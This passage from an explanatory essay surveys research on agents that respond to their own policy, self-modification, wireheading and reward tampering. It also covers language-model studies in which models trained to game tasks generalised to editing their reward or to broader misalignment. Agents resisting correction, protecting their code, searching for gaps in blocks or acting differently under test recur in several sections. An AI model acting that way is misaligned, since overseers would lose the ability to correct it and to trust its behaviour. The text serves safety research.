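Situations in which others respond to an agent's policy are fairly common. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) describes a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day. Careful driving prevents accidents and takes only a little longer, so it appears to be the better choice. But once people know that the car always drives carefully, they cut it off more often. Its journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

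Bell and colleagues model this with rewards and transitions that can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. They study agents that learn action values and choose actions by them, as Q-learning and Sarsa do. Their main result is a proof that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest value of all available actions, given that the agent is following that policy. The proof assumes that the agent ends up choosing the actions with the highest estimated values and that these estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. With Q-learning or Sarsa, the estimates become accurate only if the agent keeps exploring and the rewards change smoothly with the policy.

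This is because an agent with accurate estimates would switch to another action if it were better under the final policy.

In Newcomb's problem, a ratifiable policy can be a poor one. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, and a predictor fills the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the second. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its random choices. The second box contains 5. If the policy takes only the closed box with probability p, the closed box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty.

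Taking one box is therefore worth 10p, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of taking one box | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes is better by 5 under every policy, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, while the best policy, always taking one box, earns 10. An agent that usually takes one box will find, if it explores, that taking both earns about 15. That measurement is correct, but as the agent takes both boxes more often, the predictor fills the closed box less often, and the agent's reward falls towards 5.

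*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure with a predictor that knows no more than the agent does. The agent could earn a large reward for being predicted to take $5, but it learns from exploration to take the $10.

An agent that stops exploring can do better. Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent need only reach a weakly ratifiable policy, in which all the actions it takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action qualifies, so an agent that never learns the reward for taking both boxes can keep earning 10.

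A mask on taking both boxes would have the same effect. Taking both boxes once, while the predictor still expected the agent to take one, would be worth 15. If the mask were removed permanently, this kind of learner could settle only on the policy that earns 5. These two values were equal in the hall, but here they differ by 10, and a single trial would reveal only the higher one.

An agent may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when it is the best available. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and gets 10 if Death goes to the other one and 0 otherwise. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to each city as often as the agent does. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, chooses each city half the time. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate except when exploring can't settle on this policy, because at any time it favours one city.

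Agents that choose by softmax did better in simulations of a variant where meeting Death in one city, Aleppo, still gave a reward of 5. They settled on the best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, if their choices became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which even these agents never converge.

### Wrong beliefs that experience never contradicts

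Game theorists have studied persistent mistakes about untried actions since at least the 1990s. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a situation in which every player does what is best given his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes, but no player ever sees anything that contradicts them, so the situation can continue indefinitely. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is the best response to the others' actual strategies.

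Halpern and colleagues describe a similar steady state for a single agent. Their example is a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. It has never missed a day, and the sun has always risen. The robot is in the same position if it keeps working and believes that the room gives no reward.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example of how even real trials can sustain a mistake. Two countries want foreign investment, and an international agency advises both to grant investors a monopoly. Each unit of investment produces a total benefit of 3 under monopoly and 4 under competition. There are two units to invest, normally one in each country. In one period out of ten, one country's government refuses to grant the monopoly, and both units go to the other country.

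If neither country granted a monopoly, the investor would still invest in both, and each would get 4. The agency's economists never see this happen, because their data include refusals by only one country at a time. They see that a country without a monopoly gets 0, while a country with one gets 3 in nine periods out of ten and 6 in the tenth, or 3.3 on average, so they conclude that monopolies are necessary. If the two governments refused independently, each 10% of the time, both would refuse in 1% of periods, and the economists would slowly get evidence of what happens without monopolies.

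Fudenberg and Levine compare this with the opposite mistake. If a government wrongly believes that permanently high taxes will raise more revenue, it tries them and learns its mistake when revenue collapses. A government that wrongly believes a good policy is bad doesn't try it, so it gets no such evidence. If the robot were free to open the door, it would likewise test a high starting estimate but not a low one.

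Players who care more about the future have more reason to experiment. If they experiment infinitely often in the situations they encounter, they end up in a Nash equilibrium. But even very patient players can keep false beliefs about events two or more steps away from normal play. The Code of Hammurabi settled some accusations by whether a person survived in a river, which relied on the belief that the guilty were more likely to drown. If people believed instead that lightning struck the guilty, a single crime could prove them wrong. The belief about the river can last much longer because testing it takes more than one departure from normal behaviour.

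Restricting what players may believe can rule out some of these mistakes. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that under a consistency requirement and certain other conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved that theorem with a counterexample. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed another restriction, in which players use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict responses to untried moves. For example, if the agency knew that investors still make a profit under competition, it could predict that they would keep investing if both countries refused to grant monopolies, before either country took the risk.

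## What follows for an agent that must not modify itself?

A robot that opens the door can judge what it finds on the other side because its goal and way of learning have not changed. A robot that modifies itself may be unable to judge the result, because the modification changes the policy, learning rule or goal it would use to do so.

Suppose the robot in the hall can send a command that sets its own reward to 3 on every step, whatever it does. It can send the command while it works, and the change takes effect at once. After that, it gains nothing by working, so it stands idle.

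A Q-learning robot that tried this would receive 3 on every step and come to value the command at 30. But its designers wanted it to work, and the original reward gives 1 for working and 0 for idling. By that reward, the command is worth only 1, for the single step of work that went with it. The robot would therefore learn a value its designers would reject, even though it recorded its rewards accurately.

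The robot would learn nothing from some other edits. If a command set the learning rate to 0 before the robot updated its table, the command's entry would keep its initial value even after the robot had executed the command. The robot may also have no reason to undo an edit, so a bad edit can be as permanent as entering the room with no way out.

### Which goal evaluates the change?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this problem for ideal agents. In its model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have on the next step. A utility function gives a number to each history of actions and observations, and ordinary reward is a special case.

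Self-modification here means replacing the rule an agent uses to turn experience into actions. Q-learning doesn't count, because it changes its table but keeps the same rule. Self-modification can happen by accident, for example when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, so a list of forbidden commands would not cover every case.

Let h′ be the history after the current step. The agent has utility function u and policy π now, and its action gives it u′ and π′ for the next step. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value the action:

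- Hedonistic: Q = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′), with π choosing later actions and each step scored by the newly chosen utility function]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u(h′) + γV(h′), with π choosing later actions and u scoring every step]
- Realistic: Q = E[u(h′) + γV(h′), with π′ choosing the next action and u scoring every step]

E is the expected value over what the environment might do. In the realistic case, π′ may choose a new policy, and the calculation follows each change.

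The three disagree about the robot's command. The first column below assumes that the robot works forever and never changes its reward setting.

| Value function | Keep working | Send the command while working |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 30 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | 10 | 1 |

The hedonistic robot scores its future with the new setting and gets 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The ignorant robot uses the old setting but assumes it will keep working, so the command seems to make no difference. The realistic robot uses the old setting and predicts that it will stop working.

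Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always gives the maximum is optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself for no reason. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

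The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers adopting a policy that would act worse, by the original utility function, after some observation that might come next. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting this policy has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, and an optimal agent doesn't adopt it. The next policy is then optimal too, and the same argument applies to the step after that.

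They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless to the agent's original goal if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent may still modify itself, for example by adopting a faster program that behaves the same way.

The theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. A block can prevent it from learning this, and Everitt and colleagues name learning about these effects as an important next step. Suppose the robot gives probability p to the command being a harmless speed-up worth 12, and otherwise expects it to be worth 1. The command's expected value is 1 + 11p, so even a realistic robot would send it if p were above 9/11, or about 82%. If its prediction were wrong, the robot could ruin itself despite having the right goal.

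The result also applies only to situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A policy it adopts may act badly in other situations, which could matter if an accident or a supervisor puts the agent in one.

A realistic agent has other drawbacks. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist correction. If it learns its goal by updating its utility function, it will have an incentive to stop the updates. It may also remove its own exploration routine, because random actions usually lower expected utility. It would then lose the chance to learn about many ordinary actions as well.

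### Agents with control over their inputs and code

An agent can also change the information that reaches it without changing its goal. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to show it anything, including the maximum reward of 1 on every step.

An agent that plans ahead doesn't need to have used the box to want it. Suppose it gives probability P to the box existing, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

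P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, this happens by the time the probability reaches two thirds. The argument depends on the agent having explored enough to become this confident. Blocking the box wouldn't prevent that if the agent could infer from other evidence what the box does.

Ring and Orseau argue that agents whose goal is to reach a certain observation, or to predict their observations, would also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge wouldn't use it consistently, because it would learn little from its own program for the box. They argue for these results informally and give proofs where they can.

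*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a short proof for the case where the true effects are fixed. If manipulating the reward channel always gives an observed reward of 1, and working on the task gives at most some lower amount, manipulation is the better policy. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.8 on the task reward, manipulation has a return of 10 and the task has a return of at most 8. The proof only compares observed rewards, so it doesn't show whether an agent that has never manipulated the channel would learn that manipulation is better.

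Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent can either keep its original program or become a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to give no reward. An optimal reward-maximizing agent sets the box to give the maximum reward of 1 for as long as its program is intact. Because it gets reward only while its code survives, it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

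Such an agent can also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes a survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent chooses action 0, then restores the program on the next step. Once the agent is confident that this will happen, it never chooses action 0 again, so it wouldn't find out if the action later became harmless.

### Rocks, diamonds and the reward function

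*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward designers intend from the reward their program calculates. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences that program in ways that break the designers' assumptions, either by editing the code or by interfering with the feedback that trains the program. Exploiting a flaw in an unchanged reward function doesn't count as tampering.

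The example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks, but the reward program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for each object between −1 and 1.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. Once the objects are in place, three types of agent get these rewards per step:

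| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes observed reward | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current reward function and predicts how changes would affect its behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores how changes would affect its behaviour | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

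The agent that avoids the user corresponds to the realistic agent in the 2016 analysis. It doesn't tamper to get more reward, but it protects a mistaken reward function and does the most harm here. The agent that collects the diamond reasons much like the ignorant agent. It has no reason to avoid the user because it doesn't consider how a correction would change its later choices.

The indifference that lets an agent accept correction also leaves it careless about accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore the effects of such changes, while some versions of Sarsa consider them. This fits the behavior of the Q-learning agent, which left the off switch alone but drank the whisky.

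The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. If no path leads from an agent's action through its reward function to the reward it is maximizing, the agent can't gain by changing the function. If there is such a path, the agent might gain, but the diagram alone can't show that it would.

For the agents that use their current reward function, the result requires that the reward function not directly affect the world and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on the reward function's later settings. For the agent that predicts its future behaviour, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, the agent might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

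Another option is to have the agent treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal. The agent then has a reason to make the feedback more informative. This could avoid the conflict between accepting correction and predicting its effects, as long as the agent can't influence what it should expect to learn about the goal.

### What a blocked edit leaves unknown

Suppose a block always stops the robot from sending the command. A robot with a table of values then has no evidence about the edit, so the command's entry keeps its starting value. That value doesn't reflect any judgement about changing the reward setting.

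A robot that generalizes will extrapolate from the edits it has made. Suppose it has changed its wheel speed and the brightness of its lamp, and each change raised its return slightly. It may predict that changing the reward setting would do the same. But neither edit changed how it scores its experience, the feature that matters most, so its data don't show what such a change would do. The effect could be almost anything, just as testing two switches separately doesn't reveal that a motor starts only when both are on.

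A planning robot that knows from its own program exactly what the command does could predict, without trying it, a reward of 3 on every step, followed by idleness. It values the command at 30 if it maximizes the reward it will receive, but at 1 if it judges the same prediction by its current reward function.

The two planners agree on everything that will happen and differ only in which reward function they apply to it, so more data wouldn't settle their disagreement. The two robots with rooms worth 3 and 0 behind their doors, by contrast, disagreed only because their worlds were different. The value of a self-modification depends on whose goal is used to judge it, so that goal has to be specified.

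While the block holds, the table-based robot with an entry of 0 and the planner that values the edit at 1 look the same, because neither tries to send the command. With a mask, the planner that values the edit at 30 looks the same too, because the mask keeps it from trying. If the block rejected or overrode the command instead, that planner's attempts would be visible.

The differences can appear once the block fails. The planner that values the command at 30 sends it at once, while the planner that values it at 1 keeps working unless a separate exploration routine makes it act at random. If the table-based robot explores on 10% of steps and picks the command half of those times, it has a 99.4% chance of sending it within 100 steps. It then receives 3 on every step, and its updates raise the estimated value of the actions it has just taken. The robot had never tampered before because it had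 not learned what the command would yield, and this did not prevent it from tampering once the block failed.

### Would an agent that never tried tampering want to?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that seek reward for its own sake. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

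Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that behaviour, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. Later, the robot becomes capable enough to understand that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but this would train it to press buttons and to care less about rubbish. If it cares about rubbish by then, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

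Turner grants that theorems can guarantee convergence to the policy with the most reward. But they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive, so he thinks we can conclude little about real agents from them. If a robot might press the button by accident early in training, he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

By the policy-gradient formula, an agent gets no direct reinforcement for an action it never takes, which explains why the robot might not have learned to want the button. The claim that it will refuse the button later also assumes that it has learned to care about the rubbish itself and that it judges changes to itself by that goal, as a realistic agent does. Blocking the button allows time for both to happen but doesn't ensure either.

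The main objection is that a planning system, which searches through predicted futures for the one with the most reward, can find the button without having pressed it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, credits the writer gwern with arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's essay now carries a note that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. Turner also accepts that AIXI, an idealized agent that plans to maximize reward, would take control of its reward.

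So people disagree partly because they have different algorithms in mind. If an agent explicitly searches for reward, tampering becomes attractive as soon as its model correctly predicts what tampering would do. A policy trained only by reinforcement doesn't have to contain such a search. The case of a trained network that has learned to plan is unsettled, because nobody chose the goal its plans serve.

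There are two further reasons to doubt that such a network would always learn to care about the task. First, the reward a person gives rarely matches the task exactly, so an agent might earn slightly more throughout training by working out what will please the person. It could learn to think about reward this way without ever touching the button. Second, a language model is trained on text about rewards and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner said in the essay that he hadn't yet analysed how this earlier training affects his argument.

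Turner also answers the claim that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, training selects for reaching the goal as much as for getting reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people don't mainly pursue that. These examples show that the inference is invalid, but not how often training produces an agent that seeks reward anyway.

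### Tests with language models

Researchers have tested whether language models that learn to exploit flawed tasks go on to do worse things they weren't trained to do. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) distinguishes specification gaming, where a model gets a high reward without doing the intended task, from reward tampering, where it changes the function that calculates the reward. It reports that Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models on tasks they could game and found that sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, could generalize to more serious gaming.

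Denison and colleagues also gave their models an opportunity to edit the reward function. The models did so in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, or at most about 0.15%. Even a small rate is informative, because a table-based learner could not generalize from flattery to editing a reward function. But the rate may be low because the models assign tampering a low value, fail to recognize the opportunity, or simply sample that answer rarely.

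*Honesty to Subterfuge* is about models that receive feedback and try again within a single conversation. Such a model could learn to game a task from attempts it makes after training has ended, even if its training record contains no such attempt.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models additional training on synthetic documents, then trained them in the company's real coding environments. Models that learned to hack their rewards also became misaligned in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes that effect as strong and consistent.

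The study's own experiments used only reinforcement learning and had a different result. The model learned hacks that depended on the situation and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments. But it didn't become broadly misaligned, and it generalized little beyond seeking success or reward when doing so was fairly easy.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up Anthropic's result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some misalignment outside Anthropic's production environments. A commenter on their post pointed out that the rates were low on every test except Frame Colleague and that the error bars were fairly wide. Models prompted to hack showed the most misalignment on average, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's findings.

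These studies use different models, training data and tests, so their results don't give a general rate of untried tampering. The different results of the Anthropic study and the one with only reinforcement learning suggest that the documents a model reads beforehand could matter a great deal, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the gap. Most of the tests also measure other kinds of bad behaviour, and a model might deceive a colleague without being inclined to change its own reward, or the other way round.

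The most relevant finding here is that hacks carry over to new environments. A model can attempt something it never practised, so the absence of tampering in training isn't enough to predict what it will do when a new opportunity appears.

### An edit that helps now and harms later learning

An agent can judge an edit to itself by the right goal, measure a real improvement, and still damage its ability to learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this in supervised learning, where a program learns to label examples. Suppose a program with 100 labelled examples rewrites itself to store them all in a lookup table. It then makes no errors on those examples, but it may do no better than guessing on new ones.

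Wang and colleagues measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for the family of rules that label numbers by whether they exceed some threshold, and infinite for a family that can memorize any list.

A self-modifying program provably keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of every hypothesis family its edits can lead to. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it must hold whatever process generates the examples. Without a limit, a program that makes every edit with a provable immediate benefit can turn a learnable problem into one where no amount of data is sure to be enough. The demonstration of this uses a goal that directly rewards extra flexibility, but any goal carries the risk if it permits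 unlimited growth in VC dimension.

Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts an edit only if the new family stays within a preset limit and the error on separate validation data falls by at least

2ε + τ

Here ε is the margin of error of each measurement, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. Suppose the program has a measured error of 0.30, with ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01. The edited version must then have a measured error of 0.25 or less. If it does, the old version's true error is at least 0.28 and the new one's is at most 0.27, so the edit lowers the true error by at least τ. These bounds hold with a probability the designer can choose in advance.

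The rule also limits the number of edits. Each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least 0.01, so if the error starts at 0.28 and the best rule within the limit has an error of 0.18, the program can accept at most ten edits.

In one experiment, a program without a limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, while one with the limit reached 0.350, about 14% lower. This illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice. Large neural networks often learn well with far more flexibility than these guarantees allow. Wang and colleagues reply that a single large network may do well while hundreds of edits accumulate risk. That is plausible, but the theorem covers independent examples from a fixed source, and an agent's actions change what it sees next.

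*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training. Human feedback and other corrections work only if the agent can learn from them. An edit might make later corrections ineffective without changing the agent's current behaviour. Testing only behaviour would miss this, so a tester would also have to check whether the edited agent can still learn.

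### Comparing ways to prevent self-modification

Designers can block edits with a mechanism outside the agent, penalize attempts, change how the agent evaluates edits, or test each edit on a copy of the agent, but each approach leaves something unlearned.

| Design | What the agent or its designers can learn | What stays unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Block independent of the agent's estimates | Whether the agent attempts the edit, unless a mask hides it | What the edit does, and what the agent would do without the block |
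| Penalty on attempts | The cost of an attempt | What the edit does, and whether a larger gain would outweigh the penalty |
| Evaluation by the current goal | What the agent's model predicts | Whether the model and the goal are correct |
| Trials on a copy | How the edited copy behaves in the test | How it behaves outside the test or much later |

An independent block, such as a file that the agent has no permission to change, works whatever value the agent gives the edit. This is a major advantage because the agent may have no sound basis for its estimate. But if the agent estimates the edit's value at 30, the block doesn't correct that estimate. A capable planner then has a reason to look for a gap in the block, much as an earlier agent learned to defeat the filter that stopped its actions. The block also has to cover indirect routes, including damage to the hardware and interference with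 the people who supply feedback.

A penalty discourages attempts, but the agent can weigh it against what it expects to gain. Suppose the robot loses 5 each time it sends the command, and the block fails with probability q. If the robot maximizes the reward it will receive, an attempt is worth

−5 + 30q + 10(1 − q) = 5 + 20q

An attempt is worth more than the 10 the robot gets for working if q is above one quarter. With a perfect block, an attempt is worth only 5, so the robot stops trying. The penalty therefore works best where the block is already reliable. Raising the penalty to 25 would make an attempt worth at most 5, but only if the edit couldn't cancel the penalty, and an edit that changes the reward setting at once might cancel it.

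A penalty can also discourage good modifications. Everitt and colleagues point out that some modifications make an agent faster without changing its behaviour, and that it could be hard to write a utility function that allows only these. Their theorem shows that a realistic agent doesn't need the penalty if the theorem's assumptions hold.

Of these designs, only evaluation by the current goal removes the agent's reason to tamper, but it depends on an accurate model of the edit and a goal worth keeping. Designers could reduce the risk from a wrong model by making the agent pessimistic about edits it doesn't understand, though it would then also reject some useful edits.

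Trying an edit on a copy lets the original program evaluate the result by its original goal. In the hall, the designers could run an edited copy of the robot and watch it stop doing its job. The copy would record a reward of 3 per step, but the original reward function would give it nothing for idling. This trial would provide evidence that the edit has low value without the original robot ever making the edit.

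*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a statistical test for edits that an agent proposes making to itself. The test compares the agent with and without the edit, and testers can check the results at any time without invalidating them. It divides a fixed allowance for error among all the edits. For example, the first might get 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, for a total of at most 5%. If each test instead had a 5% chance of passing a harmful edit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent harmful edits would pass.

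This matters because the agent chooses what to propose and may find edits that exploit weaknesses in the test. An edit also changes the situations the agent will meet after adopting it. The method can correct for this shift only if there is a known limit on the shift's size, and the paper leaves open whether the overall guarantee still holds when the agent keeps proposing its own edits. The method rejects an edit when the evidence is too weak, and it may keep doing so indefinitely.

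Even a well-designed test can miss rare behaviour. If an edited copy acts badly in one situation out of 1,000, a test of 500 independent situations has a 61% chance of missing it. An agent might also behave differently when it recognizes a test, as the evolution strategy did when it completed its task in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Testing a copy can't safely reveal every effect of an edit when those effects depend on real access or on how people respond over many years.

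The designs work better together, since they fail for different reasons. An independent block can stop the agent from modifying itself while testers study a copy, and an agent that evaluates edits by its current goal has less reason to look for a way around the block. If an edit passes, the testers can allow it, but someone outside the agent should keep a saved version of the original and be able to restore it, because an edited agent may see nothing wrong with itself.
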